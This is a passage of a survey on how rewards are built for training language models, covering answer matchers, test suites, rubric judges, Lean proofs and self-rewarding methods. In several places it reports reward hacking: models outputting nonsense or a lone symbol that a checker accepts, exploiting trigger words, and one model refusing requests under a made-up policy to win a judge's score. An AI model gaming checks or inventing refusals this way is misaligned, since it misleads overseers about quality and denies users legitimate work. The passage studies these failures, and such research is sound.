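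Later work found the same curve without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms adjust a language model on preference pairs without first training a network to score responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses as a stand-in for true quality. The formula above fitted these rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The problem persists without a separate reward model, which suggests that much of it comes from learning from a limited set of preferences.

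It is still hard to predict how much training a given dataset can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect. DeepSeek could not have used their curve to predict how far it could train R1 on 66,000 preference pairs.

Learned rewards can also fail in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, discusses process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model against one of these and then rephrased its solutions. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the model had learned was a writing style. Agrawal and colleagues found that training a small model with a process reward model cut its accuracy on school mathematics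 problems from 71% to 31%.

### Correct answers that a matcher rejects

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because they seemed harder to exploit than learned ones, and many researchers agreed. According to Gupta and Joshi, Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that RLVR practically eliminates reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. A compiler applies the rules of a programming language exactly, but the reward also depends on the code that extracts the answer, the stored reference answer and the choice of tests, any of which people or models can get wrong.

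Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used answer matchers for mathematics. They collected 8,000 model responses to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label each one correct or incorrect. People checked 1,000 of the labels and agreed with nearly all. On responses from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were right, but the matchers recognised only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset.

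Most of the rejected answers had the right value in an unexpected form. A matcher may reject "3 hours" when the reference answer is "180 minutes", or "0.5π" when it is "90°". Writing a rule for every such case takes time and knowledge of the subject. Huang and colleagues found that the matchers missed more correct answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve harder problems, which have more complicated answers. On general science questions, one popular matcher recognised only 47% of the correct answers.

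When a matcher wrongly rejects a correct answer, GRPO can discourage that answer more strongly than it encourages any of the accepted ones. Suppose four attempts at a problem are all correct, but the matcher rejects one because it gives the time in hours. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the three accepted attempts each have an advantage of +0.58 and the rejected one has −1.73.

The settings of a matcher can matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle. Another setup accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so it would have accepted 12,001 when the reference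 was 12,000.

Models adapt to quirks in the rules that score them. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. This avoided the checker's fault, but it also meant that the rule unintentionally determined the language of the answers.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Software tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting programs that are wrong, because they check only a limited number of inputs. For example, if the tests for a sorting program use only lists without repeated numbers, a version that deletes repeats will pass.

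Liu and colleagues measured the size of this problem on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. When they increased the number of tests 80-fold, the measured success rates of language models fell by up to 19–29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. On MBPP, another set of exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger suite rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of these were wrong on inspection, so the larger suite had also rejected correct samples.

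Tests for larger programs have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems that a model has to fix by writing a patch, a set of changes to the code. Rajan built an automated attacker that searched for patches known to be wrong that would still pass the tests, and it found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Language models then wrote additional tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. Trying to repair a test suite can therefore make it reject correct programs. DeepSeek's filter, which relied on submissions known to be correct, guards against this.

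Even a deterministic checker can reward the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues studied puzzles in which a model must find a general rule that explains how examples are labelled. The checker tested only whether the model's answer produced the right labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list each example's label instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In training, the checker's reward and the true success rate began to diverge at about step 250. A stricter checker, which also tested the answer on equivalent versions of the puzzle, prevented this divergence.

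### Random errors and errors that a model can trigger

All these percentages describe how often checkers are wrong, but training also depends on how the errors are distributed. Gupta and Joshi start with errors that are random for a given kind of answer. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

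$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, so the model has nothing to learn from. When $J$ is below 0, training favours wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues compared two checkers on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ is 0.896. The other, a language model, rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ is 0.502. If the errors were random, the rule-based checker would preserve about nine-tenths of the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, and the language model would preserve about half.

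Training can still work with much worse rewards than that. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of only 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on the same problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But this tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of the questions. Experiments by Rad and colleagues suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones at the same $J$.

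Errors in a checker are far more dangerous when the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker altered to accept wrong answers if the response included the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the intact checker. When opening with the word "Certainly" had the same effect, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage, because correct answers still earned more reward.

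The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward this brought. An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. A checker that almost never makes mistakes on ordinary answers may have one loophole that the model rarely finds at first, and the checker's error rate then rises as training reinforces use of the loophole.

Some faults in a test suite are nearly harmless. When Zhang trained a model on MBPP's incomplete tests, the reward was about eight points higher than with better tests, but accuracy on other problems barely changed. The wrong programs that passed the tests had no common feature that the model could reproduce.

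### Adding a model to the checker

Matchers err mainly by rejecting correct answers, so one remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues did this with a small language model. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this hybrid checker averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with the matcher alone. Training took 25.7% longer, but more training with the matcher alone did not close the gap.

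The researchers then trained the small model for checking. Among the answers that the matcher had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones instead of 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it worked worse as a reward. After about 450 rounds of training with it, the reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o marked as correct fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of nonsense, which the checker accepted.

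Another checker, xVerify, did not fail this way. It gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they tested only one checker of this type in training.

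When Huang and colleagues submitted an empty symbol as the answer, the original small checker model accepted it 23.6% of the time, but the model in training never exploited this weakness. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover it. If so, a checker that worked well for one model may fail when a developer uses it to train a better one.

### The two kinds compared

Learned rewards take more resources to build but are not always slower to use. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that rule-based checks need no GPU memory but often take a long time, for instance when a program has to run. To avoid waiting, DeepSeek ran the checks while the model was still producing other attempts. A reward model does need GPU memory, and one with R1's architecture has hundreds of billions of parameters.

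| | Rule-based reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Where human judgement enters | The program, reference answers and tests | The examples, and the instructions or guidelines behind their labels |
| Suitable tasks | Mathematics with short answers, code with tests, puzzles, format | Writing, conversation, safety, and other tasks that a program cannot check |
| Typical errors | Matchers reject right answers in unexpected forms; thin test suites accept wrong programs | High scores for features that merely accompany good responses, such as style |
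| Under heavy optimisation | Often stable, but a model can exploit a loophole every time once it finds one | Quality tends to rise and then fall while the reward keeps rising |
| How to correct a fault | Edit the program, answers or tests | Collect new examples and retrain |
| Main costs | Preparing problems, answers and tests; running time | Labelling examples; training and running a large network |

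### Two ways of recording human judgement

Both rule-based and learned rewards can be used for objective criteria, such as whether 39 + 13 equals 52, and for criteria that depend on people's preferences, such as whether a story is charming. For example, DeepSeek wrote its preference for reasoning in a single language as a rule that counts words, and developers also train reward models to recognise correct solutions in mathematics.

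Both people and models can contribute to either kind of reward. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test cases for the rule-based coding reward. For the learned helpfulness reward, people defined a helpful answer and DeepSeek-V3 applied that definition to pairs of answers. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards for safety, from 2024, combine the two approaches, since people write the rules and a language model decides whether a response satisfies them.

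Both kinds of reward record people's decisions about what counts as good. With a rule, people state the decision in general terms and the program applies it literally, even to cases they did not foresee. With a reward model, people supply examples, or instructions for labelling examples, and the model extends the pattern to new cases. It can therefore score a story that nobody has judged, but its errors are hard to anticipate because nobody chose how it would treat responses unlike those in the examples.

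For developers, the main difference is how easily they can find and correct a mistake. An engineer who notices that a rule-based matcher rejects "3 hours" can add a unit conversion and test it the same day. The faults in R1's helpfulness reward model were spread across the parameters of a very large network, so there was no single line to correct. DeepSeek dealt with them by using the reward only for the last 400 training steps.

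## What can replace a rule where no program can check the answer?

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks such as writing, for which they could not build a reliable reward. A program can score almost any text, but the score may have little to do with quality. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order in a new summary. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on this score and another on its own comparisons between its summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second copy had a win rate of 99%. The copy trained on ROUGE-L wrote summaries about a fifth as long.

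Developers have looked for better ways to turn a judgement of quality into a number. Some list the criteria for a good answer, and others have a language model reason before giving a score. In mathematics, they can also restate the task so that a program can check the answer.

### From a list of criteria to one score

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with a weight. A language model acting as judge reads a response and decides which criteria it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

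$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria have positive weights if they describe things a response should contain and negative weights if they describe things it should avoid. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. A response should advise cooling the burn under running water (1.0), explain when to see a doctor (0.7) and mention a clean dressing (0.3). It should not recommend ice (−0.9). The absolute values of the weights add up to 2.9.

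| Response | Water | Doctor | Dressing | Ice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, but leaves out the dressing | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |
| Covers everything, but recommends ice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |
| Refuses to answer | No | No | No | No | 0.9 / 2.9 = 0.31 |
| Covers everything, and says to burst any blisters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2.9 / 2.9 = 1.00 |

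The refusal scores 0.31 only because it doesn't mention ice. The response with the bad advice about blisters gets full marks because the rubric doesn't cover blisters. If these four responses formed a GRPO group, the one with the bad advice would have an advantage of +1.05, compared with +0.65 for the accurate response that left out the dressing.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote a rubric for each prompt and labelled each criterion as essential, important and so on. The researchers chose the numerical weight for each label by hand. They also tried a version without weights, where the judge read the rubric and gave the whole response a single rating from 1 to 10.

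The best version improved scores on HealthBench-1k by up to 28%, in relative terms, compared with simple Likert scoring, in which a judge rates the response on a numerical scale. It also matched or beat rewards based on reference answers written by experts. HealthBench-1k is a sample of 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote its rubrics, so people still supplied the criteria for judging whether the training had worked.

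### When the judge is too generous

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a response with something it doesn't contain, or because the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two problems.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on medical and science questions. In each subject, a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) graded the model's responses against rubrics in one run, and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) did so in another. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, graded the same responses against the same rubrics. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

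Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were ones the panel unanimously found the response did not meet. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common error, in a third of the cases, was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion, even though the grading instructions explicitly required judges to fail such responses. Judges also gave credit for claims that a response only implied, or accepted a response because it was on the right general topic.

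Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, they were still rising when training ended. The weak judge's own reward rose almost to the end, so it did not reflect the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no panel. They showed the trained model a rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores were highest, so a developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

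### When the rubric leaves something out

Better judges cannot fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

The panel also rated the responses on a seven-point scale without using the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The model had learned to write long answers that mentioned everything in the rubric but contained more false claims.

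The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight depended on whether a response included something, and only 9% on whether it was correct or avoided something. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the link between this imbalance and the decline in quality is a correlation. They also ran each configuration only once, and their panel consisted of language models that may share faults with the judges.

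This finding makes the result from Gunjal and colleagues harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that even the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench give 76% of their weight to whether an answer includes particular points. A model trained on one set of rubrics and tested on another can therefore do well by covering more points, whether or not a doctor would prefer its answers overall.

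*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to how the criteria are added up. In a weighted sum, points from other criteria can offset a serious mistake, as they did for the response that recommended ice. One alternative is to group related criteria and give credit only if the response meets all of them. Suppose "recommends cool water" and "does not recommend ice" form one unit worth 1.9. The response that recommends both cool water and ice then loses the whole unit, and its score falls from 0.69 to 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34.

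Grouping the existing criteria in this way, without rewording them, recovered a third of the appropriateness that the answers had lost in training. Having the judge score the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%. Both methods left more than half of the loss, so combining the criteria differently does not make up for what the rubrics leave out.

### Judges that reason before they score

Scalar reward models, such as the one that scored R1's helpfulness, produce a number without written reasoning. A reasoning judge writes an analysis of the response before scoring it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning judges with scalar models and rule-based matchers.

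The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a matcher cannot reliably check. As its judge, they used the much larger Qwen3-32B, which they trained on the small model's attempts. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each attempt correct or incorrect, and the judge received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The table shows how the small model then performed, on average, in five mathematics competitions.

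| Source of the reward | Sees the reference answer? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 35.2 |
| Rule-based matcher | Yes | 35.7 |
| Best of three scalar reward models | No | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B judging its own attempts | No | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, without training as a judge | No | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without training as a judge | No | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 43.4 |
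| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 43.2 |

The trained judge did as well without the reference answers as with them. It also beat a matcher used on easier problems, those with simple answers. Training on those problems brought the small model to only 39.6.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the best results require a judge that is considerably more capable than the model it is training and that has learned from that model's own outputs. Judges trained on other models' outputs gave less accurate rewards. The need for a more capable judge seriously limits self-improvement, because a developer has no stronger model to judge its strongest one. The small model still gained 3.6 points by judging itself, less than half of what it gained from the trained judge.

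Training with a mediocre judge can be worse than not training at all. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on problems whose answers were matrices, equations and other complex expressions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 31.8. With a small model built specifically to compare answers, the score fell to 9.5. That small model had still agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of 168 difficult cases, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B.

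These results come mostly from mathematics, where questions have correct answers. The advantage over scalar models was less consistent on open-ended requests. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses to ordinary users' prompts, it scored 43.9 on AlpacaEval after correction for length, against 43.0 for the best scalar model. In creative writing, one of the scalar models did slightly better (15.8 against 14.7).

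How well a rubric works also depends on the language model that applies it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced a trained reward model with a general-purpose language model that used the same rubric, and the average score of the model being trained fell from 54.9% to 51.5%. The paper attributes the drop to the general-purpose judge giving too much credit to fluent reasoning that misses a subtle constraint.

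### Winning over the judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning judges on general requests, which have no correct answer. They borrowed the design that Gao and colleagues had used to study over-optimisation. GPT-OSS-120B served as the "gold-standard" judge. The researchers used its scores to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train other models.

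Models trained with the smaller judges that gave a score immediately followed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's reward kept rising while the gold-standard score fell. Models trained with the smaller judges that reasoned first scored very highly with the gold-standard judge too. The two kinds of judge had differed much less on an ordinary test of agreement with the gold standard, so such a test is a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training.

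Liu and colleagues then read what the successful models had written. A version of Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the user's request, claiming that it broke a usage policy. The model then made up a policy to fit the request and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores, even though the researchers had already added a rule and formatting safeguards against manipulation to the judge's instructions.

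The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 picks the better response, this small model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models, including o4-mini. A developer looking only at the scores would have concluded that the training was a great success.

The reasoning judges had to reason at length to reach even this result, and they had to learn from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold-standard judge did not have the same effect. The method also takes a lot of compute. The researchers used as many machines to run the judge as to train the model, for about 120 hours.

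People had chosen the criteria in this experiment. The instructions to the gold-standard judge emphasised helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and following the request precisely. The trained model met none of these criteria, but its text led the judge to rate it as if it had.

Exploits can be much simpler. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the behaviours that have raised scores from judges. It also introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to see how a model learns to exploit them during training.

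*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes a judge that scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, ahead of a judge with 235 billion parameters. When the developers used this judge to train a model for Indian languages, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% on tasks that called for English. The model often copied the Indian-language source text. The developers did not release this version. They recommend setting a fixed limit for such properties and penalizing the model only when it goes outside the permitted range.

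The same report explains how mixing a judge with a rule-based checker can give the judge a larger share of the training than planned. The developers planned to use the judge for 70% of the prompts and a right-or-wrong checker for the other 30%. The software discarded any group of answers that all received the same score, which removed between 35% and 49% of the checker's groups. It kept all of the judge's groups because the scores in each one varied. The judge's share of the training was therefore about 80%.

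*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes judges whose scores behave like probabilities, so that about 80% of the responses scored at 0.8 are correct. Current judges are often overconfident. A calibrated score would reflect a judge's uncertainty, but calibration still requires a definition of "correct", which many writing tasks lack.

### Making proofs checkable

In mathematics, developers can avoid relying on a judge's opinion by having the model write its proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Developers can therefore reward proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training.

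*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in this way. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, using a search guided by a neural network, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted, so no one had to supply the proofs.

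At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof needed days of computation, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is false in Lean, though it looks obviously true. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so if a is 2 and b is 3, then a − b is 0 and the left side is 3. A mistranslation like this does little harm during training, because disproving the statement is still good practice. It would matter a great deal in a competition, and people translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof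 by hand.

Most proofs are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot read. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a verifier that DeepSeek trained to grade them. The researchers wrote a short rubric that gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts used it to grade proofs written by a model. DeepSeek then trained the verifier to predict the grades, with a reward of

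$$1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the expert's grade and $s'$ is the verifier's.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right grade earns full marks even if the error it describes does not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the grade, and added its verdict to the verifier's reward. On DeepSeek's own measure, the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

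The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. The model also had to grade its own proofs, and the accuracy of those grades counted for 24% of the reward. If a proof deserved 0 and the model graded it 0 with a sound explanation, the model earned 0.24. If the model graded the same proof as perfect, it earned nothing.

As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one and had other runs check the errors it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human graders altogether. The finished model used a great deal of computation to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

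Lean's designers fixed the rules of valid proof, and its kernel checks each proof against them, so persuasive writing cannot affect the result. DeepSeek's verifier can grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, but it is a neural network trained on experts' grades, so a model could in principle find flawed proofs that it marks as correct. Neither approach works for short stories, because there is no agreed definition of a correct story.

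### Can a model write the criteria?

In most of these systems, people chose the criteria, or at least the examples and instructions behind them. Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand takes too long for large training runs, so developers increasingly have models write the rubrics.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that models writing rubrics often add requirements the task never stated. If the task is to book a table for two on Friday, a rubric might also require the agent to check the dress code. An agent that meets only the two real requirements then scores 67% instead of 100%. A model that writes the rubric and applies it in the same step also tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. The remedy is to write the rubric from the task alone, before the judge sees any attempt.

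It is also unclear whether a model judges better with a rubric it wrote itself. *C2* (2026) notes that rubrics improve a judge's verdicts but typically come from people or larger models. To study self-written rubrics, the researchers used pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more attractive style, since a good rubric should direct attention to substance. They measured how far a rubric moved the judge's confidence towards the correct choice, and examined high-quality and low-quality rubrics separately.

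Other studies have found ways to improve the rubrics a model first drafts. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a model revises its rubrics using pairs of responses generated for the purpose. Judges picked the better response more often with the revised rubrics than with directly generated ones in all 15 combinations of judge and test, with relative gains of 3% to 12%. For agents, *SkillCoach* (2026) reports that repeated revision raised a rubric's coverage of human-identified key points from 72% to 84%. Neither result answers the question in *C2*, whether a judge does better with a self-written rubric than with none.

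*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases part of the reward on criteria that the model writes itself. The same model solves mathematics problems and proposes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate, fixed model decides which attempts meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer is above 0.2.

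Suppose the first two of four attempts are correct and the first three meet a certain criterion. The correlation between meeting the criterion and being correct is 0.58, so the criterion passes. If all four attempts met it, it would not help tell them apart, and the system would discard it. The model is rewarded for the share of its criteria that pass, so it learns to propose better ones.

The larger of the two models tested, with eight billion parameters, scored 37.5% on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 34.8% after training that rewarded only the final answer. It improved on six of the seven tests and did slightly worse on the seventh, a set of medical questions. It even improved when the researchers rewarded only the reasoning. But that experiment still depended on reference answers, because the system used them to decide which criteria counted. Sheng and colleagues note that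 they have not tested the method on tasks without checkable answers.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* addresses such tasks without human annotations or a stronger teacher. The judge compares responses in pairs and gradually takes on new criteria, so the reward keeps changing and is harder to exploit. The model kept improving past 1,000 steps, while earlier methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred. Readers preferred its stories to the original model's about 70% of the time. Because people made this comparison, it is the best evidence here that a model can improve at open-ended writing with little outside help. The result is consistent with *SERL*, where a model ranked its own responses in pairs and its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, though another language model did that scoring.

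A model can also propose a criterion that something else then checks. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a text and a second, the critic, names a single point on which the text is probably wrong. An external validator checks that point. The critic earns the reward if the text is wrong on that point, and the writer earns it if the text is right.

The method rests on a simple equivalence. If $R(c)$ is 1 when a text meets criterion $c$ and 0 when it does not, the text meets every criterion in a set $C$ exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

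$$\prod_{c \in C} R(c) = \min_{c \in C} R(c)$$

A critic that reliably finds the weakest point removes the need to list and check the others. In eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% but needed almost six times as many checks.

The critic picked out a claim, and a validator used Wikipedia to check whether it was true. For programming tasks, the critic proposed a test case and a program ran it. A critic could also criticize a story's ending as dull, but no validator could settle whether that criticism was right.

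## Can a model's own confidence or agreement serve as its reward?

Most of the rewards described so far depend on something besides the model in training, such as a reference answer, a test suite or a stronger judge. An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own outputs or the probabilities it assigns to them, so developers can train on problems without known answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this is useful because reliable answers are expensive to collect and become harder to obtain as models reach or pass the level of human experts. Researchers have tried rewarding a model for agreement among several attempts at a problem and for its confidence in each attempt.

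### Voting on the answer

Zuo and colleagues introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) in 2025. At about the same time, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, proposed a very similar method called Self-Rewarded Training. For each problem, the model makes several attempts. A program extracts the final answer from each one and finds the most common answer, $\hat{a}$. The reward for an attempt $y$ is

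$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = \hat{a}]$$

which is 1 if the attempt ends in the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Everything else works as in RLVR, with the majority answer in place of the reference answer. The vote adds almost no cost, because the training algorithm needs a group of attempts anyway.

Suppose four attempts at a problem end in 12, 12, 7 and 15. Majority voting gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives the first two attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the correct answer is 12, these are the same rewards that checking against a reference answer would give. If the correct answer is 7, training makes the only correct attempt less likely. Even then, not every reward is wrong, because the attempt that ended in 15 still correctly gets 0.

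Voting works because correct attempts all give the same answer, while wrong attempts often give different ones. If a model is right 40% of the time and its other attempts are spread over a dozen wrong answers, the correct answer will usually win a large vote. It will lose if half of the model's attempts give the same wrong answer.

The early results were impressive. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer among 64 attempts from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on three collections of problems and tested it on other competitions. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. After training on either of two collections, it matched a model trained on the true answers. After training on the third, DAPO,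 which has about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of that model's final performance.

People still collected the problems (some later systems have the model write these too), wrote the program that extracts and compares answers, and chose agreement as the criterion for reward. Because the program has to match answers, voting works for equations, where correct solutions end in the same number, but not for essays, since two good ones almost never match.

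### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards don't need a final answer to compare. They use the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, the model is confident. If many tokens have similar probabilities, it is uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. One reward is simply the negative of the average entropy over the response, so lower uncertainty earns more.

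Self-certainty is a related reward. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Other methods reward the probability of the whole response, or the average log probability of its tokens.

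He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most other attempts | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Low token entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Repetitive text |
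| Average log-probability | Tokens that the model considers likely, on average | Repetitive text |
| Probability of the whole response | A response that is likely as a whole | Very short answers |

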